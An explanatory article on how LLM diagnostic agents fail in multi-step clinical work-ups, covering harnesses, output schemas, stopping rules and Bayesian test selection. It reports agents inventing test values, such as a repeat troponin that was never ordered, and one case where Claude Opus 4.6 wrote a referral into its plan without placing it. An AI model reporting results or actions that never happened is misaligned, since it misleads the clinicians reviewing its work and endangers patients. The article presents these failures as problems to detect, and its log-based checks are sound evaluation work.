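# Reliability of LLM agents in multi-step clinical diagnosis: output formats, stopping rules and fabricated test results

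## How a diagnostic agent works and the three ways it fails

A diagnostic agent is a computer program that works through a patient's case step by step. It asks questions, orders tests, reads the results and eventually submits a diagnosis. A large language model, the kind of software behind ChatGPT and Claude, does the reasoning. The rest is ordinary code that passes on the model's orders and returns the results.

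An exam question that supplies all the findings mostly tests a model's medical knowledge. An agent that has to collect the findings itself can also fail in three other ways. It can write an order that the code cannot use, settle on a diagnosis before it has the evidence to support it, or make up a test result.

### The model and the loop around it

A language model computes how likely each possible next word or word fragment is, given the text so far, then picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. It follows the same procedure whether it writes a blood value that a laboratory measured or one that merely fits the sentence. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a bare model as a "stateless text-completion engine". The model keeps no memory between calls, so Anthropic's *API usage primer for Claude* tells developers to send the full conversation again with every call.

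*Agentic Large Language Models*, a 2026 textbook by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, describes an agentic model as a language model plus a harness, the code around the model. The harness determines, among other things, what the model sees, which tools it may call, how results come back and when the run may stop (*Natural-Language Agent Harnesses*, 2026).

The harness sends the model its instructions and the case so far, and the model writes some text. A parser, the part of the harness that picks machine-readable orders out of text, looks for an order. The harness carries out the order, adds the result to the end of the text and calls the model again. Each cycle of this loop is a turn. Programmers call the order a tool call. The model only writes the order, and Anthropic's *How tool use works* states that "The model never runs anything on its own". In a hospital, carrying out an order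 could mean placing a request in the laboratory's system, while in a research test it may only mean looking up a value in a stored record.

The agent therefore learns everything about the patient through the harness. *The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems* (Zhu, Tian and colleagues, 2026), a survey of medical agents, builds its formal definition on the fact that the agent observes only indirect and incomplete evidence of the illness. Because all of this evidence passes through the harness, the harness can log every finding the agent has received, which nobody can do for a human doctor.

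Developers use a schema and an action space to keep the loop under control. The schema specifies which fields a valid order must contain and what type of value goes in each. OpenAI's *Function calling*, a guide for developers, recommends fixed lists of allowed values to rule out invalid orders, and describes a "strict mode" that makes the model's calls fit the schema reliably instead of on a best-effort basis. The action space is the set of orders that the harness can carry out, so the agent cannot get a test that is not in it, however sensible the request.

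A stop sequence is a string that halts generation when the model produces it. In Anthropic's interface, the developer supplies the strings, and the reply records which one the model produced. Diagnostic agents need stop sequences because a model that has just ordered a test may go on to write the result itself. In this kind of text, a result usually follows an order.

The turn cap is a fixed maximum number of turns, after which the agent must answer or the case ends. The developer's choice of cap can greatly affect accuracy. *AgentClinic* (Schmidgall, Ziaei and colleagues, 2026), a simulated clinic for testing diagnostic agents, normally allowed 20 interactions with the patient and the test equipment. Cutting the limit to 10 reduced the accuracy of GPT-4, a 2023 model, from 52% to 25%. With a limit of 30, accuracy was slightly lower than with 20.

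### One case in four turns

In this invented case, a 58-year-old man comes to an emergency department with chest pain that began an hour ago. The harness gives the model this description, instructions and a schema that allows five tests by name: `ecg`, `troponin`, `chest_xray`, `d_dimer` and `blood_count`. Every order needs two fields, the test and a whole number of hours to wait before doing it. A separate command, `DIAGNOSE`, submits the answer. The stop sequence is `RESULT:` and the turn cap is ten.

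In the first turn the model writes `Chest pain for one hour, so an ECG first. ORDER {"test": "ecg", "wait_hours": 0}`. Its next word would be `RESULT:`, and there generation halts. The parser skips the opening sentence, finds the word `ORDER`, reads what stands between the braces and compares it with the schema. Both fields are present, `ecg` is on the list and 0 is a whole number. The harness requests the ECG, a recording of the heart's electrical activity, and adds the finding to the text: no ST elevation. (ST elevation is the change in the trace that marks one major type of heart attack.)

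The model now receives the whole text again, with one more finding added. It writes `This does not rule out a heart attack. ORDER {"test": "troponin", "wait_hours": 0}`. Troponin is a protein that damaged heart muscle releases into the blood. The laboratory reports 9 nanograms per litre, which is below its upper limit of 14 for a healthy person.

That result is normal, but troponin takes hours to rise, so a sample this early does not rule out a heart attack. In the third turn the model writes `One early value is not enough. ORDER {"test": "troponin", "wait_hours": 3}`. Three hours later the value is 86.

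In the fourth turn, the agent ends the case by writing `DIAGNOSE {"diagnosis": "heart attack without ST elevation", "evidence": "troponin 9, then 86 ng/L after 3 h"}`. The parser finds the `DIAGNOSE` command, and the harness stores the answer and exits the loop. The man goes to the cardiology ward.

### An order the software cannot use

Suppose the model had written `ORDER {"test": "cardiac enzymes", "wait_hours": "stat"}` in the second turn. A nurse could act on this order, but the parser cannot, because "cardiac enzymes" is not on the list and "stat" is not a number. This is a format failure, which means output that the harness cannot parse or carry out, or that breaks the prescribed structure.

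Software detects this kind of failure immediately, and the harness's developer decides how to handle it. The harness can return an error message and let the model try again, which uses one of the ten turns, or it can end the case. A more lenient parser can instead guess that the model meant troponin, which will usually be right but will occasionally order the wrong test. Length limits cause a related problem by cutting an order off in the middle. Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback* gives developers a few lines of code that detect the cut and repeat the request with a higher limit.

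Researchers can remove format failures from their results by rerunning the failed replies. Sarvari and Al-fagih (2025), in *Rapidly Benchmarking Large Language Models for Diagnosing Comorbid Patients*, asked language models for diagnoses on 1,000 hospital admissions, in a single step without an agent loop. They accepted a run if refusals and replies in the wrong format affected less than 0.25% of the diagnoses, and otherwise reran the failed replies until the run met that limit. This is a reasonable way to compare medical knowledge, but the published accuracy reveals very little about how often a model breaks the format, which a clinic would want to know.

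Some format failures are harder to spot. For example, the model might write `I would send a troponin now and then review him.` and stop without placing an order. In the standard loop that Anthropic describes, the harness continues only while the model is calling tools; any other ending means either a final answer or a problem that the developer's code has to handle. A carelessly written harness would record the sentence as the man's diagnosis, and an evaluator would then count a formatting error as a medical one. OpenAI's interface lets developers require at least one call in every reply, which prevents this particular failure. But none of these measures guarantees that an order makes sense, since one with `"wait_hours": 30` instead of 3 still fits the schema.

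### A diagnosis after one troponin

Suppose the first two turns again show no ST elevation and a troponin of 9. In the third turn the model writes `DIAGNOSE {"diagnosis": "muscular chest pain", "evidence": "ECG without ST elevation, troponin 9 ng/L"}`. The order is well formed and both findings are real, but the man is having a heart attack. The harness closes the case and he is sent home.

This is a premature conclusion, a diagnosis given before the agent has gathered the evidence needed to support it. A stopping rule is the condition under which the agent ends testing and either diagnoses or hands the case over. The harness in this example has no stopping rule of its own apart from the turn cap, so the model ends the case whenever it writes `DIAGNOSE`. A developer could add a rule that rejects a diagnosis for recent chest pain until the log contains two troponin results, and that rule would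 work here. But somebody has to think of it in advance, along with similar rules for headache, fever and everything else that brings people to an emergency department.

Comparing the answer with the true diagnosis also does not show whether the agent concluded too early. If the model had answered "heart attack" after the single normal troponin, its answer would have been scored as correct but would still have been premature. To find such cases, an evaluator has to check which tests the agent ordered before it answered.

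Doctors call the human version of this failure premature closure. Graber, Franklin and Gordon (2005), in *Diagnostic error in internal medicine*, define it as the failure to continue considering reasonable alternatives after reaching an initial diagnosis. They examined 100 diagnostic errors and found that faults in thinking contributed to 74 of them, with premature closure the most common cause. Watari, Tokuda and colleagues (2022), in *Cognitive Bias and Diagnostic Errors among Physicians in Japan*, found that 76 of 130 physicians (58.5%) blamed premature closure at least in part for their most memorable diagnostic error. That figure is a rough estimate because the physicians judged their own mistakes from memory. They also named about three biases per error, so the shares of the different biases overlap.

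It is also unclear whether premature closure causes errors or only describes them. Al Essa, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Premature closure underlies bias in medical diagnosis in students*, gave 58 medical students written cases, some of which contained a misleading detail. When the detail came early, accuracy fell from 27% to 11% and the students spent less time per word on the case, as expected if they had already made up their minds. When it came late, accuracy fell to 17% with no significant change in reading time. The students had been told to work as quickly as possible, which may have enlarged the effect. In a commentary on the experiment, Norman (2026), in *The stories the data can tell*, objects that a program that only calculated probabilities correctly would also shift towards the wrong disease after such a clue. On that view, much of what looks like bias is just the effect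 of misleading evidence.

Premature conclusions can be identified in agents without considering psychology, because the log records which tests the agent ordered. This makes the concept narrower than it is for doctors. *From Possible to Probable to Sure to Wrong* (Newman-Toker, 2013) discusses a 44-year-old man whose doctors treated him for inflamed blood vessels in the brain. Repeated scans showed the lesions growing, but the doctors kept their diagnosis until a second biopsy, four months after he first came in, revealed a brain tumour. They had plenty of test results but had stopped taking them seriously. An agent that received the troponin of 86 and still diagnosed muscular pain would be making the same kind of mistake. In the sense used for agents, this is not a premature conclusion but bad reasoning about evidence the agent already has.

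### A troponin that nobody measured

In the last version, the model again orders one troponin test and gets 9 ng/L. It then writes `DIAGNOSE {"diagnosis": "muscular chest pain", "evidence": "ECG without ST elevation; troponin 9 ng/L, repeat after 3 h 10 ng/L"}`. The model never ordered a repeat test. The 10 is a fabricated result, meaning a finding that the agent states as a test result although no test returned it.

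The parser accepts both this answer and the correct one. A doctor who reads the summary is also likely to accept it, which makes this version more dangerous than the plain premature diagnosis. Someone who knows that one early troponin is not enough would have questioned an accurate summary, but the invented value removes the reason to do so. Zhu and colleagues judge that no current system fully runs clinical workflows on its own, so a clinician will normally still review the answer, but would have to open the log to notice anything wrong.

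The stop sequence does not help here. It prevents the model from writing a result straight after an order, whereas this value turned up inside the final answer, in a field where the schema expects evidence. (A schema can even encourage fabrication, if it demands a value that does not exist yet and does not let the model leave the field empty.)

Ordinary code can still catch this failure by comparing the answer, which cites two troponin results, with the log, which contains only one. The check has to use the log, because a rule that looked for two troponin values in the agent's own summary would find them and pass the case. Numbers are easier to check than findings such as "lungs clear", where the code has to determine whether two different phrases mean the same thing.

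Engineers disagree on whether the harness should check the agent's claims. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* proposes leaving reasoning to the model, with a harness that "does not second-guess model outputs". *What makes a harness a harness* (2026) recommends that the harness detect where the agent's claims differ from the real state of things, and verify that state with ordinary code. For diagnosis, the second approach seems clearly better because the log already contains the information needed for the check. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes a similar problem outside medicine, in which an agent tells a customer that a flight is booked. It advises evaluators to look for the reservation in the database instead of trusting the message.

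### Misread and simulated results

A wrong value in an agent's answer may be a misread result rather than a fabricated one. For example, the laboratory may return 86 and the agent may report 8.6, or call 86 normal when it is not. The log contains a matching test for a misread result but none for a fabricated one. A prediction such as "A repeat troponin would probably be normal" may be poor medicine, but it is not fabrication because it does not present a guess as a measurement.

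In research evaluations, the test environment sometimes makes up findings. In AgentClinic, a separate language model acts as the measuring equipment, reporting examination findings from the case file when the doctor agent requests them. No case file covers every test an agent might order. When a test isn't in the file, the environment can either refuse the order or generate a plausible value, called a simulated result. To the agent, a simulated result looks like any other, since it arrives through the harness and appears in the log.

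Suppose the agent in the chest-pain case had ordered a D-dimer, a blood test for clots, and the patient's record contained no result. The environment would supply a normal value, and the agent would cite it. An evaluator who checked the answer against the original hospital record instead of the log would find no D-dimer and count the result as fabricated, even though the agent had accurately reported what it received.

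## What published prompts and control software demand of the agent

Several research groups have published the prompts, or written instructions, that they gave their diagnostic agents along with each case. Some also describe what their control software does when the model does not follow the prompt, which matters at least as much.

### Four published protocols

SDBench, a benchmark built from 304 difficult cases in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, has the shortest prompt. Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025), in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, kept it minimal so that they could compare models from different companies fairly. The model writes each order between tags, which are labels in angle brackets, as in `<test>CBC</test>` for a complete blood count. Questions to the patient and the final diagnosis have their own tags. A turn may contain tests or questions but not both.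 This rule suits the benchmark's accounting, which charges $300 for a run of consecutive questions as one doctor's visit and ends the visit at the next test order. The prompt's only guidance on when to stop is to ask for enough information to reach a diagnosis. It sets no limit on turns and doesn't require the model to name a suspected disease before its final answer.

*MedAction* (Hsu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) turns published case reports into simulated work-ups for training and testing models. It uses two prompts, and the longer one requires seven headed sections at every turn. These include a ranked list of possible diagnoses, the most important open question, the tests to order with the purpose of each, and a status of DONE or CONTINUE.

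The shorter MedAction prompt is for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. At every turn the model must give its current best diagnosis in diagnosis tags and a status of "continue" or "done". It may also order one test, using an exact syntax in JSON, a common text format for data, that names the tool and the test. The case lasts at most 8 turns. If the model has not reported "done" by then, its latest diagnosis becomes the final answer.

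The shorter prompt also pushes the model to stop early. According to the prompt, a focused work-up is usually two to four tests, and "ordering more rarely changes the diagnosis". This guidance can work as a stopping rule, but it doesn't account for the difficulty of the case. Hsu and colleagues report that cases in their own hard test set take an average of 6.81 turns with 1.92 tests per turn, or roughly 13 tests per case.

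Hager, Jungmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation and mitigation of the limitations of large language models*, replayed the hospital records of 2,400 patients with abdominal pain, a dataset they call MIMIC-CDM. Their template allows two kinds of reply. To get information, the model writes three lines labelled Thought, Action and Action Input, and the action must be a physical examination, laboratory tests or imaging. To finish, it writes Thought, Final Diagnosis and Treatment.

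The supplement to Hager and colleagues' paper has a table of typical errors and their corrections. "Run a CT scan of the abdomen" should have been the action "Imaging" with the input "Abdominal CT". "Appendicitis, abdominal pain, and elevated white blood cells" should have been just "Appendicitis". Any doctor would understand the faulty versions. Two entries have no correction because the model had requested tools that do not exist, "Consult specialist" and "Consider the evidence". Consulting a specialist is often good medicine, but the evaluation counted it as a hallucinated tool because the action space did not include it.

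In *MedDialBench* (Luo, Jiang and Wu, 2026), the agent interviews a simulated patient until it writes an end-of-inquiry marker or reaches 20 turns. It must then give a specific diagnosis in response to a separate prompt. GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V3.2 averaged more than 17 turns even with cooperative patients, so the cap probably ended some of their interviews.

None of these protocols lets the agent defer. It can only continue or diagnose, and if it is still unsure at the end, it must name a disease or fail the case.

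### From a request to a rule in code

The weakest control is a plain request, such as SDBench's advice to gather enough information, which makes the desired behaviour more likely but doesn't guarantee it. Training can strengthen a request. Hsu and colleagues rewarded their model for correct diagnoses (weight 1) and for output that the harness could parse (weight 0.1). This trains the model to usually follow the format, but it can still break it.

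When a block is mandatory, the parser searches each reply for the opening and closing tags and copies out the text between them. The harness detects missing tags immediately, but it cannot make the model write the block or distinguish a considered diagnosis from a placeholder. With the longer MedAction prompt, a second language model does part of the parsing. It reads the whole reply and lists every test that the agent ordered, whichever section the order appears in. This handles untidy output but adds a component that can misread the reply.

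Schema validation, the field-by-field check from the chest-pain example, also examines the block's contents. It guarantees that no order outside the schema goes through, but the agent may never produce a valid one, even with retries.

Retries greatly reduce the share of cases that contain a failed turn. Suppose 5% of replies are invalid and a case takes ten turns. Without retries, about 40% of cases contain at least one invalid reply (1 − 0.95¹⁰). If the harness allows one retry per turn and retries also fail 5% of the time, only about 2.5% of cases contain a turn where both attempts fail. This calculation assumes that errors are independent, but in practice a model that gets the schema wrong will often repeat its mistake.

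With native function calling, the developer sends the schemas in a dedicated part of the request instead of describing the syntax in the prompt. The company that made the model trained it to write calls in a fixed form. The company's software separates the calls from the surrounding prose and passes them to the harness as data, so the harness doesn't have to search the text for orders. The arguments inside a call can still be wrong. *PhysicianBench* (Liu, Mohiuddin and colleagues, 2026) uses native calls for agents that carry out clinical tasks in a simulated hospital record system, and its harness has to catch arguments that are not valid JSON.

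Better tools may improve results considerably, but the published comparison does not isolate their effect. MedAgentBench, another test in a simulated record system, originally had agents write raw web requests, which were often malformed. In *MedAgentBench v2*, Chen, Postelnik and colleagues replaced these with tools that have named fields and added a "finish" tool that enforces the correct data types in the final answer. Their agent succeeded on 91.0% of tasks, against 69.67% for the best earlier agent, but they also used a different model, rewrote the prompt and added a calculator.

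Constrained decoding prevents format errors while the model is writing. Before each word fragment, the software works out from the schema which fragments could legally come next. It sets the probability of all others to zero and rescales the rest so that they add up to one:

p′(w) = p(w) / (sum of p over all allowed fragments)

The model then picks from what remains. In the chest-pain example, the waiting time has to be a whole number, so the model could not write "stat". The result fits the schema unless a length limit cuts it off.

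The same calculation shows how a guaranteed format can produce false content. For example, a troponin field might accept only a number when nobody has measured troponin. Suppose the model gives "unknown" a probability of 90%, "9" 6% and "8" 4%. The software removes "unknown" because it is not a number, and rescaling raises "9" to 60% and "8" to 40%. The harness then receives a correctly formatted but invented value, even though the model had given "unknown" the highest probability.

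An agent can also produce validly structured output without having done what it reports. In one run that Liu and colleagues describe, Claude Opus 4.6 included an urgent cardiology referral in its written plan but never placed the order. The plan also assumed the wrong type of adrenal insufficiency and recommended a drug that the patient should not have been given.

A gate in code, such as the rule that requires two troponin results before a diagnosis, can check some of these things. If the log does not meet the condition, the harness rejects the diagnosis, reports what is missing and continues the loop. Of the six controls, only this one can guarantee that a particular test took place before the diagnosis. Even a simple gate against repeat orders has to recognise synonyms, because Hsu and colleagues' model sometimes re-ordered the same test under a different name during training.

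As published, none of the four diagnostic protocols has such a gate on the final diagnosis. SDBench has a "Gatekeeper", but it controls access to the case file and is itself a language model. It rejects vague requests such as "blood work" and releases findings only when the agent asks for them. Physicians reviewed 508 of its replies and flagged eight as potentially problematic, which is a good record but not a guarantee. Nori and colleagues also built an agent that simulates a panel of doctors and commits to a diagnosis once its certainty passes a threshold. One language model plays the whole panel and supplies the probabilities, so the threshold is closer to a request to the model than to a gate.

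### What required fields are for, and what they invite

Designers require blocks mainly so that people can check the agent's work. The SDBench prompt allows an agent to order a dozen tests without revealing what it suspects, while MedAction's diagnosis block lets a reviewer see the leading hypothesis after every result. Hsu and colleagues used these repeated diagnoses to measure progress, which would be impossible with an agent that names a disease only once. At each turn, they counted the links between the agent's leading diagnosis and the correct one in a knowledge graph, a large map of medical relationships. They could then identify the tests after which the agent moved further from the right answer.

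A stated reason for each test is harder to interpret, and its position matters. In Hager and colleagues' template, the Thought line comes before the Action, so the reasoning can influence which test the model orders. In the sample turn of the shorter MedAction prompt, the reasoning follows the order, so it can only justify a choice the model has already made. The main model in those experiments could also reason before writing its reply, in which case the reasoning that affected the choice lies outside the block a reviewer would read.

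Required fields also carry a risk, because the model may fill them when it has nothing to report. Hager and colleagues guard against this in MIMIC-CDM. Their template shows the model an "Observation" line after each order, which the harness is supposed to fill, and they use that word as a stop sequence so that the model stops before writing a result itself. This is sensible, but it also means that their experiment cannot measure how often the models would have invented a result there.

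The longer MedAction prompt can similarly lead to unnecessary tests. It has a required section for any broader work-up beyond the main tests. On the first turn, the model may write "Not required." there only if it is fully confident of the final diagnosis. An agent that would order only one test therefore cannot fill in the section honestly. The harness also collects tests from this section, so any test the agent adds there can become a real order.

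The obvious remedy is to give the agent a valid way to leave the field empty. In the sample exchange in the MIMIC-CDM supplement, the model requests a physical examination, which needs no further input, and writes "N/A" in the Action Input line, which accepts any text. Chen and colleagues tell their agent never to return an empty result, and the agent answers −1 when the record contains no value. This is better than forcing a guess, but another program might treat the number as a measurement. An explicit entry such as "not done" would be safer.

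Language models do invent clinical values. *Generative large language models in the clinical management of Alzheimer's disease*, a review of 11 studies, cites one in which GPT-4 invented 3 scores on the MMSE, a common test of memory and thinking, and the older LLaMA-2 invented 27. Those counts do not show whether a required field prompted the inventions. Mandatory fields could plausibly cause models to fabricate results, and the probability example shows how, but these documents do not demonstrate that this happens.

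### What the harness does with bad output

Harnesses differ in how they handle a model that writes "Perform a physical examination" as plain text, without the required label or tool call. Hager and colleagues' harness returns the examination findings anyway and records a format error. Liu and colleagues' harness treats any reply without a tool call as the final answer and ends the run.

Whether the harness tolerates faulty orders can change the score more than a better model would. Hager and colleagues tested models based on Llama 2, from 2023, which made errors in their orders once every two to four patients. The best of them still diagnosed 54.9% of cases correctly, partly because the harness tolerated those errors. If the harness had ended each case at the first faulty order, and every error fell on a different patient, a quarter to a half of the cases would have ended without a diagnosis.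 If the errors were also equally common in the cases the model got right and the cases it got wrong, its accuracy would have dropped to between 27% and 41%. A hospital whose software tolerates fewer errors than the research harness should expect accuracy closer to these lower figures.

Scoring rules for the final answer have a similar effect. When a model gives several diagnoses, Hager and colleagues score only the first. A model therefore fails if it lists the correct disease second, although a doctor might find the answer useful.

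Returning an error message gives the model a chance to recover, but the message can also influence what it does next. In the sample exchange, the model requests a tool called "Surgery" after a CT scan shows an inflamed appendix. The harness returns an error that lists the three valid tools and prompts the model to provide a diagnosis and treatment instead. The model then correctly answers "Acute Appendicitis". The message did no harm here because the model had already recognised the disease, but it could encourage a premature diagnosis if it followed a badly written request for a test the patient still needed.

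Liu and colleagues' harness also ends the run if the same tool returns the same error five times in a row, or if the agent makes no new call for 15 steps. This saves computing time and stops endless loops, but a persistent format error then counts as a failed clinical task.

Some harnesses penalise unsuccessful orders. In the MedAction simulation, ordering a test that the case report does not mention returns "UNAVAILABLE" and still uses one of the 8 turns. Hsu and colleagues acknowledge that this penalises many reasonable routine tests, since case reports leave them out. The harness gives the same reply when it fails to match the agent's wording to a test that is in the report, so nobody can tell from the reply which of the two happened. SDBench charges in dollars instead, which affects the cost score but not accuracy.

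Most of these protocols force an answer when the agent reaches the limit. MedAction takes the latest diagnosis, and MedDialBench asks for one. Hager and colleagues' harness first summarises the findings when the text approaches the model's limit of about 2,400 words, and forces a diagnosis if that does not free enough space. Forcing an answer simplifies scoring because every case is either right or wrong. But it also gives full credit to an agent that had not settled on a diagnosis and happened to have the right guess at the limit, a case that should go to a doctor in a clinic.

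When an agent places a valid order for a test that is missing from the record, the reply can also distort the score. *Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents* (2026) describes a harness that returns "N/A" for blood values missing from the hospital record. Nori and colleagues began with a similar reply, "Not Available", but abandoned it after pilot studies because it revealed which requests departed from the original case. They switched to simulated results that were not marked as simulated.

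In their longer prompt, Hsu and colleagues instead tell the model to treat an unavailable test as a reason to "PIVOT" to a different diagnosis. This may well improve accuracy in a simulation built from case reports, because the reports tend to include the tests that mattered. But the harness attributes the missing result to equipment maintenance or a lack of specialised staff, and in a real hospital neither would be evidence against the disease the test was meant to detect.

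## The theory of when to stop testing

A turn cap or a prompt that recommends two to four tests is the same for every patient. An agent using decision theory would instead weigh the next test's likely benefit for each patient against its financial cost, delay, discomfort and risk. By this standard, a test has no benefit if its result cannot change what the doctors do next.

### Weighing the next test against its cost

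Foo and Chang (2026), in *Optimal Stopping in Sequential Clinical Prediction*, write this rule out for a single disease that doctors either treat or leave alone. Let p be the probability that the patient has the disease, given all the results so far. Treating is a mistake with probability 1 − p, and not treating is a mistake with probability p. The expected cost of deciding now is the smaller of two products:

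D(p) = min[ (1 − p) × cost of an unnecessary treatment, p × cost of a missed disease ]

The alternative is to pay for the next test, see the result and face the same choice again. If V(t) is the lowest expected total cost from stage t onwards, and c is the cost of the next test, then:

V(t) = min[ D(p), c + E V(t+1) ]

E is the average over the test's possible results, weighted by their probabilities. At the last stage no tests remain, so V equals D(p), and working backwards from there gives V at each earlier stage. The agent should stop as soon as the expected loss from deciding now is no greater than the expected loss from continuing.

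In three of their four examples, Foo and Chang count a missed disease as five times as bad as an unnecessary treatment. Treatment is then the better choice whenever the probability of disease, p, is above 1/6 (about 17%).

They apply the rule to old public datasets, using ordinary statistical models instead of language models. In 303 patients examined for heart disease, an exercise test cut the average cost of wrong decisions from 0.486 to 0.424, for an assumed price of 0.02. Imaging and invasive tests cut it by only another 0.008, at a further price of 0.04, so the cheapest policy was to stop after the exercise test. Yet the model with all the tests predicted best. Its AUROC was 0.898, against 0.861 after the exercise test. (AUROC is the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen sick patient a higher risk than a randomly chosen healthy one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.)

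For breast tumours the full pathology review was worth its price, and for diabetes stopping after glucose, body mass index and age was cheapest. But the prices are only illustrative, and the diabetes result depends on them because stopping at the first stage cost 0.446 and stopping at the second cost 0.447. The analysis also uses one stopping point for a whole group of patients, whereas the formula is meant for one patient at a time.

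### A worked example

Suppose a patient has a 0.30 probability of disease. A test is positive in 90% of people with the disease (a sensitivity of 0.90) and negative in 80% of people without it (a specificity of 0.80). The agent rules the disease in at a probability of 0.85 and rules it out at 0.10. It can repeat the test, and the errors of the two tests are independent given whether the patient has the disease.

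Out of 100 such patients, 30 have the disease, and 27 of them test positive. Of the 70 without it, 14 also test positive. After one positive result, the probability of disease is therefore 27/41, or 0.66, and the agent continues testing. A second positive raises it to 0.90, and the agent stops and diagnoses the disease. Of the 59 patients whose first test is negative, only 3 have the disease, a probability of 0.05, so the agent stops after that result too. A positive followed by a negative gives 0.19, so the agent continues testing.

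The second positive raises the probability this much only because the errors are independent. If another condition in the patient caused the first false positive, it may well cause a second. If the second test always gives the same result as the first, a second positive leaves the probability at 0.66.

Now suppose the agent overrates the test, taking its specificity to be 0.95. After one positive it calculates a probability of 0.89, which is above the limit, and stops one test too early. The true probability is still 0.66, so about a third of the patients it diagnoses this way do not have the disease. A language model can make the same mistake without any explicit arithmetic, by stating too high a confidence or by counting one finding twice because its own summary repeats it. Raising the limit to 0.90 would fix this case, but the developer would have to know how overconfident the agent is.

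Foo and Chang describe a check that can reveal such errors. Before the first test, the patient's probability of disease has a 41% chance of ending up at 0.66 and a 59% chance of ending up at 0.05. The weighted average is 0.30, the same as the starting probability. A correct probability should stay the same on average, because it should already include any expected change. The overconfident agent's estimate would rise from 0.30 to an average of 0.39. The check works only for the probability of one named disease. Confidence in whichever disease is leading should rise on average, because testing is meant to raise it.

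Fixed limits such as 0.85 and 0.10 are a shortcut and can lead to a different decision from the full calculation. With the five-to-one weighting above, treating this patient immediately gives an average loss of 0.70, measured in unnecessary treatments. If the doctors test first and treat only after a positive result, 14 patients in 100 get unnecessary treatment and 3 sick patients go untreated, for an average loss of 0.29. The first test is therefore worth ordering if the test itself adds a loss of less than 0.41.

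After a positive result, a second test can't change the decision by itself. Even a negative result would leave the probability at 0.19, above the treatment threshold of 0.17, so the doctors would treat either way. But a third test could then lower the probability to 0.03 and spare the patient the treatment. An agent that looks two tests ahead should therefore continue if each test costs less than about 0.14, while an agent that looks only one ahead would stop too early. Many practical designs look only one test ahead because the number of possible test sequences grows very quickly.

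### Three ways to get the probabilities

The arithmetic is easy once the probabilities are known. But a real patient has dozens of possible diseases and tests, and the designs differ most in who or what supplies the probabilities for them.

Ruhrberg Estévez, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025), in *Timely Clinical Diagnosis through Active Test Selection*, get them from the language model. Their system, ACTMED, first asks the model for the current probability of the disease. For every available test, the model then imagines a range of plausible results for this patient and estimates the probability again after each one. ACTMED scores each imagined result by how far it would move the probability from p to a new value q:

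shift = q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln[(1 − q)/(1 − p)]

It averages the shift over the imagined results and picks the test with the highest average, adjusted for cost if prices differ. The test in the worked example would score about 0.23 at the start.

The stopping rule uses the same measure. The developer chooses a fraction, and the agent orders another test only if the expected shift is at least as large as the shift from moving the current probability that fraction of the way towards 50%. With a fraction of one half, the agent in the worked example would order the first test, then continue after a positive result and stop after a negative one.

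With GPT-4o, a 2024 model, and a limit of three tests, this rule used an average of 2.41 tests for hepatitis C, 1.90 for diabetes and 1.09 for kidney disease. Ruhrberg Estévez and colleagues report accuracy similar to or better than that of the same model choosing all three tests without the calculation. Three clinicians and two senior medical students judged 94.5% of the test choices and risk updates reasonable. The evidence covers only about 1,000 patients and yes-or-no questions about one disease at a time.

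ACTMED's weak point is that its stopping rule relies on the model's own probability estimate. If the model wrongly puts a disease at 2%, the predicted shift from any single test will probably be too small to justify continuing, and the agent stops. The model also invents test results by design. This is harmless as long as the harness keeps them separate from the real ones, but an invented value that entered the case notes would become a fabricated result.

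*MOBAYES* (Kesmen, Elhassan and colleagues, 2026) calculates the probabilities with ordinary code instead of the language model. The code applies Bayes' rule, as in the worked example, to a table of how often each symptom or other finding occurs in each disease. It then chooses the question that should reduce the uncertainty most. The language model words that question and classifies the patient's reply, but is never given the probabilities.

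The classification includes one of five confidence labels, which the code converts into a weight w between 0.05 and 1. The code then replaces each probability P from the table with w × P + (1 − w). If the positive finding in the worked example came from a patient who said "I think so", which has a weight of 0.5, the finding would raise the probability from 0.30 to 0.40 instead of 0.66.

The code asks at least 12 questions before giving a diagnosis, so that the answer doesn't mostly reflect how common each disease is. After that, it gives a diagnosis as soon as the leading disease reaches a set probability. If no disease reaches it before the questions run out, the code abstains.

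On 50 simulated patients with 49 possible diseases, MoBayes with the small model GPT-5.4-nano diagnosed 78% correctly, while the much larger GPT-5.4 alone diagnosed 60%. But the table MoBayes used came from about a million records of the same synthetic population as the test patients, and GPT-5.4 never saw those records. In another experiment, GPT-5.4 wrote the table and also supplied the symptom frequencies for generating the patients. MoBayes with the small model then scored 70%, compared with 72% for GPT-5.4 alone and 52% for the small model alone. So the Bayesian code greatly improves a weak model, but much of its lead over the strong one seems to come from better data.

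The adjustable limit is an advantage for hospitals. Raising it from 0.20 to 0.95 reduced the share of patients who got a diagnosis from 96% to 64%, and increased accuracy among those diagnosed from 81% to 88%. However, Kesmen and colleagues used the same 50 cases to choose the limit for their main results and to calculate those results. Their preferred limit of 0.20 also comes from a score that gives equal weight to making a diagnosis and getting it right, which few hospitals would do.

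If the probabilities were right, diagnoses above a limit of 0.95 should be correct at least 95% of the time. With five of the six language models tested, between 83% and 90% were correct, although each figure rests on only 25 to 32 cases. One likely reason is that the code treats symptoms as independent given the disease, so it counts related symptoms as separate evidence. Another is incorrect input, since in about half of the 83 wrong diagnoses the system had recorded as present more than two findings that the patient did not have. Exact arithmetic can't correct these input errors, some of which may have come from the simulated patient and others from the model that classified the replies.

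A developer can also train the agent to stop at the right time. *Language Agents for Hypothesis-driven Clinical Decision Making with Reinforcement Learning* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2025) does this with LA-CDM, which uses a small open model with 7 billion parameters in two roles. In one role, the model names the most likely disease and rates its confidence from 0 to 10. In the other, it reads that hypothesis and either orders a test or gives a diagnosis.

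Training rewards a correct diagnosis, penalises a wrong diagnosis or a format failure, and deducts the price of each test. The prices are scaled so that ordering every test cancels out the reward for a correct diagnosis. A further reward depends on the model's stated confidence c, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. This reward is ln(c) when the hypothesis is right and ln(1 − c) when it is wrong. A model that is right 66% of the time gets the highest average reward by stating 0.66. If it stated 0.90 instead, it would score slightly higher when right but far lower when wrong.

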